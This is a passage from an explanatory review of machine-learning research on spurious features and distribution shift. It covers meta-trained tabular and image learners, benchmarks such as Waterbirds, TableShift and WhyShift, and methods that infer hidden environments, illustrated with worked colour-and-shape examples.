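| CelebA | 26.0% | 68.5% |

Balanced queries made no clear difference on Waterbirds, where the background was faint, but they helped greatly on the other two datasets. On Waterbirds-severe, the resulting learner also outperformed two classifiers trained separately on each support set. The classifier with ordinary training reached 75.7%, and the one trained with GroupDRO, which uses the group of each example, reached 86.9%.

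### Resistance to one background only

Harutyunyan and colleagues next tested the Waterbirds-trained learner on tasks that were not part of its training. It did well on those without planted features, distinguishing pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy from 100 support examples, and pairs of amphibian or mammal species with 98.5% accuracy from 512.

On Waterbirds-severe, however, it classified every majority example correctly and every minority example incorrectly, so its answers always followed the added numbers. It also did badly when the task was to predict the background in the original photographs, with the type of bird as the spurious feature. Its accuracy was 54.4% overall and 9.3% in the worst group.

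Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect that the learner ignores the Waterbirds background specifically. They tested this by having it predict the background again, this time in episodes balanced so that the bird gave no information about the background. The learner reached only 58.5%, but this is weak evidence because a linear classifier reaches only about 65%. The better evidence is that the background became harder to recover in successive layers of the network, which did not happen in the conventionally trained network.

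It is unclear how the learner recognises the background when every episode shuffles the numbers. It probably does not memorise positions, because accuracy stayed the same when Harutyunyan and colleagues applied random rotations, which mix all 768 numbers together. Shuffling and rotation both preserve how strongly a pattern varies between photographs, so the learner may have learned to follow the strongest pattern that fits the labels. In Waterbirds that pattern would be the bird, and in Waterbirds-severe it would be the added numbers.

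### Grafting one class's features onto another

A learner that resists unfamiliar spurious features probably has to practise on many different ones. Harutyunyan and colleagues created them from iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. They used 191 species for training and held out 48 for testing. Each of four million training episodes used two species:

1. Draw 200 photographs of each species for the support set.
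2. Choose up to 199 of the 768 positions at random.
3. In 10% of each species' photographs, replace the numbers at these positions with those from photographs of the other species. They call this *grafting*.
4. Draw 400 queries and graft half of each species in the same way.

Suppose any large group of positions separates the two species perfectly before grafting. The chosen positions then indicate the right species in 360 of the 400 support examples, or 90%, but in only half of the queries. The remaining positions are always right, so the best predictor relies on them. It can identify them from the support set because they have no exceptions there.

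This makes the task easier than the colour-and-shape example, where the spurious feature, colour, has fewer exceptions than the stable one, shape. A learner trained only on grafted episodes could therefore reduce its errors by relying on the features with the fewest exceptions, and would then choose colour in the colour-and-shape example.

On the held-out species, the best version of the learner reached 99.1% accuracy on minority examples. Ordinary training on each support set reached 98.4%, so this test hardly distinguishes the methods. Waterbirds was a harder test because its spurious feature did not come from grafting. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 256 support examples. In the rows marked "groups given", the input also included each support example's spurious feature value.

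| Learner | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on grafted episodes, groups given | 92.2% | 2.3% |
| Trained on grafted episodes, groups not given | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| Trained on grafted episodes without shuffling, groups given | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.0% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary training | 88.1% | 65.4% |
| GroupDRO | 89.8% | 78.6% |

The learner transferred well to Waterbirds, where it matched the learner trained on Waterbirds (92.1%). But nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar support example, did equally well, since the 768 numbers mainly describe the bird. The balanced queries did little to improve this transfer. In a simpler version without group information, the learner scored 90.0% after training with balanced queries and 89.7% after training with skewed ones. The variety of tasks may have mattered more than the planted change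 between support and query sets.

On Waterbirds-severe, the learner followed the added numbers almost every time. GroupDRO reached 78.6% with support sets of the same size and skew, so a method given the group labels can do far better. Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the size of the added list and found that the learner handled it until its size reached about 40% of the average photograph's. They suggest that the learner specialised in grafted features, which occupy at most about a quarter of the positions, whereas the added list changes all of them. They do not know why the learner trained without shuffling failed less badly.

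They conclude that a general learner probably needs practice with many kinds of spurious features. They also think that a learner with data from only one environment generally needs someone to mark the spurious feature.

### Columns that weaken or reverse

In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of TabPFN on tables from a generator they built, called O'PRIOR. TabPFN is a network that takes a labelled table (the support set) and predicts the labels of further rows (the query set) without retraining. O'PRIOR generates tables from random causal models, and an optional module then plants columns whose association with the label changes between the two sets.

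The module first standardises the label, using the mean and standard deviation from the support set. With y̌_t as the standardised label of row *t*, a planted column *j* has the values

x_tj = λy̌_t + ε_tj in the support set,

x_tj = s_j ρ λy̌_t + ε_tj in the query set.

Here λ is the strength of the association and ε_tj is random noise. The factor ρ, which is above 0 and at most 1, weakens the association in the query set. The sign s_j is +1 or −1, and −1 reverses the association.

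Suppose the label is balanced, so that y̌_t is +1 or −1, and let λ = 1 and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. A predictor that uses only the sign of the planted column has the following accuracy:

| Rows | s_j | ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support set | – | – | 84% |
| Query set, same strength | +1 | 1 | 84% |
| Query set, weakened | +1 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Query set, weakened and reversed | −1 | 0.5 | 31% |
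| Query set, reversed | −1 | 1 | 16% |

If reversals are as common as non-reversals, a planted column is right for half of the queries on average, and the best predictor ignores any column it can recognise as planted.

Planted columns are hard to recognise, however, because in the support set they look like any other column that the label influences. The best predictor therefore has to weigh each column by the chance that it is planted. Suppose 20% of the columns that agree with the label 84% of the time are planted and the rest are stable. Such a column is right for 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 77% of the queries on average, so the best predictor still uses it, but with less confidence. Such practice can train a network to give the right weight to a column that looks a certain way, even if it cannot identify which columns are planted.

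Bouadi and colleagues tested the module by training the same network with and without it, on 40,000 practice tables each time. They made this comparison with a simple set of causal models and with a richer set that also combines several types of equation in one table. The benchmarks were 21 tasks from the TabArena collection and 31 from OpenML-CC18. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms.

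| Score | Simple models, without module | With module | Richer models, without module | With module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena, AUC | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.832 | 0.819 |
| TabArena, accuracy | 0.809 | 0.813 | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| TabArena, F1 | 0.556 | 0.540 | 0.588 | 0.573 |
| OpenML-CC18, AUC | 0.741 | 0.781 | 0.831 | 0.806 |
| OpenML-CC18, accuracy | 0.664 | 0.697 | 0.743 | 0.717 |
| OpenML-CC18, F1 | 0.493 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.527 |

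The module raised five of the six scores with the simple models but lowered all six with the richer models, by 0.5 to 6.4 percentage points. Bouadi and colleagues say the module brings an independent gain, but their results support this only for the simple models. The module may have helped with the simple models just by making the practice tables more varied, which the richer models already do.

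The benchmarks take their test rows from the same source as the support set, so lower scores on them do not show that the module failed. Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks do not fully capture distribution shift. They expect the module to do better in tests that include a shift, and leave such tests to future work.

Even a test with a shift would not isolate the effect of the planted columns, because the experiment switches on four changes together. The module plants columns, rescales some columns in the query set, makes some relations drift over time, and adds a hidden cause that affects both the label and several columns. The hidden cause acts the same way in both sets, so the columns it affects remain equally useful for the queries. The best predictor uses these columns, so this part of the module does not train the model to ignore them.

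### Several environments in one table

The practice tables for TAFFY, a network described by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, come closer to Phua's design. They mix rows from several environments without marking which row came from which. Half of the tables come from a single causal model, and the generator builds the other half as follows:

1. Draw a random causal model, and choose two, three or four environments with equal probability. One of them is the unchanged model.
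2. For each of the others, choose one of the five changes in the table below.
3. Draw the same number of rows from each environment for the support set, and do the same for the query set.
4. Pool the rows and withhold the names of the environments.

| Change | What the generator does |
|---|---|
| Label shift | samples some labels more often |
| Covariate shift | samples rows near a random point more often |
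| Conditional shift | does the same within each label, keeping the share of each label fixed |
| Hard intervention | fixes some variables at constant values |
| Soft intervention | gives some variables' equations new random parameters |

An intervention affects about 5% of the variables, and always at least one, but never the label directly. The three sampling changes are mild. A label shift, for example, turns a balanced label into a split of about 72 to 28.

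These changes can create spurious features, for instance when a soft intervention alters how the label influences a column. But the support and query sets contain the same mixture of environments, and Li and colleagues state that the design introduces no shift between them. The best predictor for a practice table like the colour-and-shape data would therefore use colour.

The mixture can even reward a network for using an association that reverses between environments. Suppose colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the unchanged environment, and a soft intervention creates a second environment in which the colours are brighter and agree with the label only 20% of the time. Across both environments, colour alone is right half the time. A predictor that uses brightness to identify the environment can follow the dull colours, reverse the bright ones and be right 80% of the time. It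 still relies on colour, however, and would fail in a third environment where bright colours agree with the label.

Li and colleagues measured the benefit of mixing on TALENT, a large collection of tables. They ranked each version of their network against the same four other models, so the average rank lies between 1 (best) and 5. Mixing improved the average rank from 2.40 to 2.17. Adding the other new part of their design, which passes the data repeatedly through the same layers, improved it further, to 2.07.

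They also tested whether the environments have to share a table, by training the network on the same kinds of environments but with only one in each table. Mixing environments within tables gave the better final rank, and its lead grew during training. A network can evidently learn something useful from unmarked mixtures. However, these tests included no deliberate shift either, so a better rank need not mean more resistance to spurious features. Li and colleagues present mixing as a way to improve prediction from pooled data, not to recover causes.

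TAFFY also had the best average rank among 21 models on all 11 benchmark collections that Li and colleagues tried. This is weaker evidence about its practice tables, because the models also differ in architecture and training. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (Zhao, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared the practice tables of four such models with real benchmark tables on 21 statistical properties. Models whose practice tables resembled the benchmarks more closely tended to predict better. But this link came largely from one model that had both the closest resemblance and the best predictions, and it mostly disappeared once Zhao and colleagues removed each model's average resemblance. Comparisons that vary only the practice tables, like those of Bouadi and colleagues and the two mixing experiments, are therefore more informative.

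### Environments marked by time

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on tables in which a few of the causal links change in strength over time. A second random model determines how they change. The support set contains earlier periods and the query set later ones. Every row, including the queries, has a time index that gives the network the row's period.

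The best predictor for such episodes extrapolates the trend in how often a feature agrees with the label, so the network learns to track a spurious feature instead of discarding it. If colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in three successive years, the predictor extrapolates to 60% in the fourth year and relies more on a shape feature that stays at 75%. By the sixth year the extrapolated rate is 40%, so the predictor treats colour as weak evidence for the opposite label.

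Helli and colleagues tested their network on 8 artificial and 10 real datasets, using data from later periods than those in the support set. Its accuracy on the artificial data was 75.4%, compared with 66.5% for the strongest alternative. On the real data, the figures were 73.6% and 71.2%. On real rows from the same periods as the support set, the network was slightly less accurate than ordinary TabPFN (81.4% compared with 82.2%).

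The time index alone did not produce the gain on real data. Ordinary TabPFN had an F1 score of 0.661 on later periods with the index as an extra column and 0.668 without it, while the new network reached 0.682. Both networks were trained on the same number of tables, about 31 million. Unlike the tests of O'PRIOR and TAFFY, this one measured performance after a real shift, so it is better evidence that training on changing associations helps. The gain is modest, though, and the method needs a time index and a change that follows some pattern. It has no trend to extrapolate if an association reverses abruptly after the last training period.

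### The designs compared

The last column of the table describes the best possible predictor for each kind of episode, which a trained network may only approximate.

| Design | Support set | Query set | Environments marked? | What the best possible predictor would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phua, two halves | Planted features agree with the label 30% of the time in one half and 70% in the other | The same examples | No | Leave the planted features out, as it would coin flips |
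| Harutyunyan and colleagues, one task | The background matches the bird in 90% of photographs | The background matches in 50% | No, but one version marks the background of each support example | Ignore this background |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues, grafting | The grafted positions match the species in 90% of photographs | The grafted positions match in 50% | No, but one version marks the grafted support examples | Rely on the positions without exceptions |
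| Bouadi and colleagues, planted columns | The planted columns follow the label | The planted columns follow it more weakly or in reverse | No | Trust each column less, the likelier it is to be planted |
| Li and colleagues, mixed environments | Equal shares of two to four environments in half of the episodes, one environment in the rest | The same mixture | No | Use every feature that helps in the mixture, and infer a row's environment where possible |
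| Helli and colleagues, changing causal links | Earlier periods | Later periods | Yes, by a time index on every row | Extrapolate how each association changes |

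## The view that a predictor should keep every useful feature

Making a learner ignore spurious features usually lowers its accuracy on data like the training data, as it did for Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines on most of the real tables. Some researchers doubt that later gains make up for this loss. They argue that a model with access to every feature is usually more accurate even in new environments.

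### The break-even point

Let q be the share of cases in which colour agrees with the label once the rule is in use. The colour rule then has an accuracy of q, and the shape rule has 75% everywhere. So the colour rule is the better one as long as

q > 0.75.

Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data, and shape 75%, so colour remains the better predictor until its agreement falls by ten points. If it falls to 80%, colour is still a spurious feature, but a predictor that uses shape instead is five points less accurate.

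The same reasoning works when the rule meets a mixture of environments. Suppose a share r of future cases come from the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, and the rest resemble the training data. The colour rule's accuracy is

0.85(1 − r) + 0.10r = 0.85 − 0.75r,

which exceeds 0.75 when r is below 2/15, or about 13%. With r at 5%, the colour rule is right 81% of the time on average and beats shape by six points. But it is wrong for 90% of the cases in the reversed environment. Someone who cares about average accuracy should choose colour here, and someone who cares about the worst environment should choose shape. The dispute is therefore partly about how large a change to expect, and partly about whether the average or the worst case matters.

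### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the question on 16 tasks using tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. In each task, models are trained on data from some environments, such as certain US regions or schools, and tested on data from one or more new ones.

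Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

- A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature.
- The *arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, plus those that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them.
- An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the label and not a cause of it.

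The table for diagnosing diabetes, for example, has 25 features. Nastl and Hardt classified four as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Another 13, such as body mass index and diet, were only arguably causal, because people change their habits after a diagnosis. Six, including high blood pressure and past strokes, were anti-causal. The other two, state and year, fell into none of these groups.

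For each set of features, they trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned every method on held-out data from the training environments only. The main comparison included about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both the training environments and the new ones. Models with arguably causal features did at least as well as models with only causal features in every task. Using only causal features also did not reduce the *shift gap*, the change in accuracy between the training environments and the new one. Models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than causal models in seven tasks. Causal models lost less in only one, hospital mortality, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

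The strictly causal sets were often too small for a fair comparison. In the two intensive-care tasks they contained five of 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models often did little more than predict the majority label. The arguably causal sets are a better test. In 15 tasks, their shift gap was indistinguishable from that of the full feature set, so leaving out the other features did not visibly improve robustness.

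Adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them, even though anti-causal features should be the most dangerous, since an environment can change how a disease presents. Used alone, they predicted no better than the majority label in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

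Automatic methods did not improve the results of the causal approach. On the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could apply them, invariant risk minimisation and four related methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any features in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set on only one task, ASSISTments, which is to predict whether a student will solve a problem at the first attempt. The better subsets all left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. That skill is plainly a cause of the answer, so the exception does not support the causal view.

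They suggest that this is because, under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, a model that comes close to the best prediction in one environment also does so in the others. The colour-and-shape example is not a case of covariate shift.

In theory, causal predictors have the smallest worst-case error when features may change by any amount. Nastl and Hardt accept this but doubt that the theory's assumptions hold in tables like these. In their artificial data, causal features performed better only when a strong shift affected the anti-causal features alone. They name the pneumonia data, with its asthma patients, as a real case where causal methods might help.

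### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, which examined three of the tasks with the largest differences in accuracy. Nastl and Hardt had measured how much each feature's relation to the label changed between environments. Many of the features they had classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most. For many of the remaining features, the relation barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or lacked data on other factors that influence the label.

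As the reply points out, the study did not compare stable features with spurious ones, so it provides little evidence about features whose stability someone has tested. It is still evidence against choosing features by expert judgement about causes, because Nastl and Hardt did this with some care and most practitioners would have no better information.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation with the equation

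y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise,

where *x* is the causal feature, *r* is a list of other features, and *s* is 1 in training. The model with all features won when *s* stayed at 1, and the model with *x* alone won when *s* became −1. The break-even point between these two cases is easy to find if *x* and *r* are independent. With V as the variance of bᵀr, the first model has an extra squared error of (1 − s)²V and the second has s²V. All features are better whenever s > ½, so the association can lose up to half its strength before dropping *r* pays off. Since the equation computes y from *r* as well, *r* is really a second cause with a changing effect. What matters in this example is stability, not causation.

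### Ordinary training against methods built for new environments

Researchers had a similar argument about images some years earlier. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a common test of methods meant to work in new environments. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods. It also beat the best published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points, partly because it used larger networks and more varied copies of the training images.

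Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings. The colour-and-shape example shows why choosing them is hard. The colour rule scores better than the shape rule on held-out data pooled from the training environments, and also when each training environment is held out in turn. The shape rule would score better only on data from the test environment, and they do not accept choosing settings with that data as a valid way to run a benchmark.

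Ordinary training no longer gives the best results on DomainBed. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) credits those to later methods such as SWAD, which looks for solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, and MIRO, which adds a penalty based on mutual information. But recent methods also start from networks pretrained on huge collections of web data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether the methods themselves are improving. *Domain-Aware Pruning* also cites a 2025 finding that the success of large pretrained models on such tests often comes from contamination, meaning the pretraining data already covered the supposedly new environments.

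Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, report that on realistic benchmarks, ordinary training still often beats methods that look for invariant features. They give two reasons: the training environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and even the right features may predict poorly in the environment the user cares about.

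A third reason may be that most benchmarks seem to lack the kind of shift that exposes reliance on spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited the leading benchmarks and found that models with higher accuracy in the training environments usually had higher accuracy in the new ones too. They prove that this pattern disappears under such shifts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, for example, that Colored MNIST is the only dataset in their benchmark, DomainBed, in which the environment affects the relation between image and label.

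Averages can also hide the damage, as in the mixture with 5% reversed cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing test sets for groups of examples where the usual pattern does not hold. They argue that mixing different kinds of test examples can produce the pattern even though spurious features do harm in some groups.

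On benchmarks with strong spurious features, specialised methods can do much better than ordinary training. The method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) beat ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. It had access to a small number of unlabelled images from the test environment, which DomainBed does not allow, and some older methods with the same access did worse than ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation gained much less in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026). With 500 examples from a version of Colored MNIST, it scored 72% and ordinary training scored 69%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91% and 90%.

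### Which shifts occur in real tables

Whether spurious features do much harm in practice depends on how real environments differ. All 15 tasks in TableShift show a significant loss of accuracy in the new environment, from about 1 point for predicting income in another region to 34 points for ASSISTments in other schools. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on these tasks, and none consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular programs that combine many decision trees. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the accuracy gap between the training and new environments, but they did so by lowering accuracy in the training environments rather than raising it in the new one.

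The gap in TableShift correlated with changes in the share of positive labels (about 0.7) but had no clear link to changes in the relation between features and label. The pattern was different in WhyShift, a benchmark presented in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In 169 pairs of places or periods, accuracy fell by more than eight points from one to the other. In 87% of these pairs, a changed relation between features and label accounted for more than half of the fall.

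The table gives eight of their examples. The last column is R², which measures how well accuracy in the first environment predicts accuracy in the second across many models (1 would be perfect).

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
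| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

When the relation between the features and the label changed a lot, a model's accuracy in its training environment poorly predicted its accuracy elsewhere, and the ranking of methods varied from one shift to the next. Tree ensembles were competitive with other methods but still lost much of their accuracy.

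The two benchmarks may be measuring the same events. If an unrecorded factor lowers incomes throughout a region, TableShift would show a drop in the share of high earners, and WhyShift would show a drop in the chance that a person with given features has a high income.

A change in the relation between features and outcome hurts any fixed model, but removing features won't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues studied an XGBoost model whose accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a feature for the person's ability to speak English raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7%.

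An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in both places, 70% of graduates who speak English well have a high income, against 30% of other graduates. If 95% of graduates speak it well in one place and 25% in the other, the share of graduates with a high income is 68% in the first and 40% in the second. A learner without the language feature would treat "graduate" as spurious, but the relation is stable once that feature is included. Liu and colleagues offer their case only as an illustration, and they chose the feature after studying both places. Their case still supports the advice to keep useful features and even to collect more.

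### Choosing with a few labelled cases

Preparing for the worst case makes most sense when errors could do serious harm and no one can rule out a large change. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour matched the label 98% of the time in training, and then the relationship reversed. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained model fell to 14%, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) uses only causal variables to predict outcomes for critically ill patients, on the grounds that this is best in the worst case, but acknowledges that other variables may hold information the causal ones lack.

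A user who has some labelled cases from the new environment can check which features remain useful there. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. The causes of the disease are safe to use, but one symptom is not, because its appearance changes with skin tone. Another symptom may or may not change, and if it doesn't, a model that includes it will predict better than one that uses causes alone.

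For linear regression, they prove that choosing reliably between two such models takes a number of labelled cases proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors in the new environment. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so fewer cases are needed when the wrong choice would add more error. In the colour-and-shape example, the colour rule would be right on about 2 of 20 labelled cases from the reversed environment, and the shape rule on about 15. If colour's accuracy had only fallen to 70%, it would take more than 600 cases to separate the rules by two standard errors, but the wrong choice would lower accuracy by only five percentage points. The method cannot be used until labels for the new environment exist, and the pneumonia team could have obtained them only by sending patients home.

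## Can spurious features be recognised when the environments are hidden?

Often a user has neither labelled cases from the new environment nor a record of where the training examples came from. Methods that look for stable features compare environments, so without that record they must first infer the environments from the pooled data. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that inferring them is impossible in general, because two processes with the stable and spurious features swapped can produce the same pooled data.

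### Two processes, one table

Their example uses the percentages from the colour-and-shape example. In process A, shape is stable and agrees with the label 75% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In process B, colour is stable and agrees 85% of the time, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. With 2,000 examples from each environment, the expected counts are as follows.

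| Features that agree with the label | Process A, first environment | Process A, second | Process B, first environment | Process B, second | Pooled, either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,360 | 1,190 | 2,550 |
| colour only | 400 | 450 | 340 | 510 | 850 |
| shape only | 300 | 150 | 240 | 210 | 450 |
| neither | 100 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The last column is the same for both processes, so a learner given only pooled data has no basis for returning different rules. Suppose that, once the rule is in use, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The rule "colour" is right 10% of the time under process A and 85% under process B. The rule "shape" is right 75% of the time under A and 10% under B. More pooled data would not help, because the proportions stay the same.

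Lin and colleagues confirmed this by building a second version of Colored MNIST that follows process B. The table gives accuracy in the test environment, where the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Environments marked? | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

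Only the method that was given the environments did well on both the usual benchmark and its mirror image. Environment inference, which infers the environments from the pooled data, did well on the usual benchmark but very badly on the mirror image.

The example is not a special case. One can take almost any pooled data, pick a different set of features X′ and declare its relation to the label fixed. The remaining features X″ then have some distribution given X′ and the label, and one can split it into two different versions that average to the original. Each version serves as an environment, and together they reproduce the pooled data:

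P(X, Y) = P(X′) · P(Y | X′) · ½[P₁(X″ | X′, Y) + P₂(X″ | X′, Y)].

### What extra information is enough

Marking the environments reveals the spurious feature in the colour-and-shape example, but two marked environments are not always enough. In simulations with two features, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives cases where two different sets of features are stable across the first two environments, and only a third environment rules one of them out. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) states conditions under which the right set can be identified. Leaving out a stable feature or adding a spurious one must make the relation between the features and the label vary between environments, and a spurious feature must not exactly compensate for a missing stable one.

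The amount of data needed also depends on how much the environments differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* measures this difference by a number γ and shows that, in one class of linear models, the data needed grow in proportion to 1/γ². Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed, and when γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough. The paper also constructs cases where an exhaustive search finds the stable direction from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can do the same if a related search problem is as hard as the paper assumes. These are worst cases, and the assumption is unproven.

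If no one has marked the environments, another recorded variable Z, such as a date or a location, may be enough. The method of Lin and colleagues learns to divide the examples into groups using Z alone. It picks the division under which the current model's features look least stable, and trains the model to do well on features that stay stable even so. They prove that it finds the stable features if two conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions:

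- Once the stable features are known, no grouping based on Z gives further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some grouping based on Z changes its relation to the label.

Suppose the 4,000 examples carry dates, and the first environment supplied the earlier half. We can measure, in bits, how uncertain the label remains once we know a feature. Under process A, knowing colour leaves 0.610 bits, and also knowing which half an example comes from lowers this to 0.595. Knowing shape leaves 0.811 bits, whether or not we know the half. Under process B, knowing the half lowers the uncertainty left by shape from 0.811 to 0.802 bits and makes no difference for colour. We can therefore use the dates to tell which process produced the data, although the signal is small.

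In an artificial test with a time index, the new method reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 16.8% for environment inference. Invariant risk minimisation reached 85.5% when given the true environments.

Z must be neither a cause nor an effect of the label, which rules out many of the columns a user might try. Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data, training on continents other than Africa and testing on Africa. Their method scored 66.1% with location as Z but 62.5% with climate, a gap they attribute to climate itself being informative about land cover. Choosing Z therefore takes some causal knowledge, though much less than drawing a full causal graph.

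### Guessing the environments from a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use no extra variable. They start from an ordinarily trained model, which they expect to rely on the spurious feature:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data in the ordinary way.
2. Keep this model fixed, and divide the examples into two groups so that the relation between its output and the label differs as much as possible between them.
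3. Treat the groups as environments, and train a new model with invariant risk minimisation or GroupDRO.

On the colour-and-shape data, the reference model is the colour rule. One division that satisfies step 2 puts the 3,400 examples that the rule classifies correctly in one group and the 600 that it misclassifies in the other. Colour then agrees with the label for every example in the first group and none in the second, while shape agrees for 75% of the examples in each (2,550 of 3,400 and 450 of 600). If the Invariant Causal Set Covering Machine received these groups as its environments, it would exclude colour and return "shape".

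The method makes the same division under process B, where "shape" is the wrong answer. If the reference model had used shape, the groups would have had 3,000 and 1,000 examples, with colour right for 85% of each, and the method would have chosen colour. In this example it picks whichever feature the reference model did not use. It therefore relies on the better predictor being the spurious one.

Creager and colleagues tested this dependence by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% noise, colour predicts better than shape, and their method matched or beat invariant risk minimisation with the true environments. With less than 10% noise, shape predicts better, so the reference model learned shape and the method failed, while ordinary training did well. The method worked at every noise level when they supplied a hand-written colour classifier as the reference model, but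 writing such a classifier requires already knowing which feature is spurious.

The assumption holds well enough on some standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for GroupDRO using the true groups. The method worked better on this dataset when the reference model was not fully trained, perhaps because networks learn easy features such as background colour early in training. On a dataset of toxic online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, but the settings for that task were tuned using worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

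The method can also fail when the reference model does use the spurious feature. For the colour rule, dividing the examples by their labels satisfies step 2 just as well as dividing them by the rule's mistakes. Dividing by label puts all the positives in one group and all the negatives in the other, so shape looks as unstable as colour. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that a method free to assign each example separately can make stable features appear unstable.

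*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two requirements for the inferred groups: the share of each label must be the same in every group, and every spurious association must vary between groups. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the inferred groups fell far short of the first requirement. The ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. With those ratios, a yes/no feature that is right for 75% of the examples with each label in both groups would be right 90% of the time in one group and 34% in the other when it points to the first label. This difference would come entirely from the label ratios.

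The second requirement fails when there are several spurious features. Suppose each image also has a coloured border that agrees with the label 80% of the time, independently of colour once the label is known. The reference model still follows colour, because colour is right more often when the two disagree. Dividing the examples by whether the model classified them correctly reveals that colour is spurious, but the border agrees with the label 80% of the time in both groups, so the new model keeps using the border. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. Their own method groups examples by the reference model's predictions and reweights them to balance the labels, but its guarantee also depends on an ideal reference model.

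### Hidden contexts in the order of the examples

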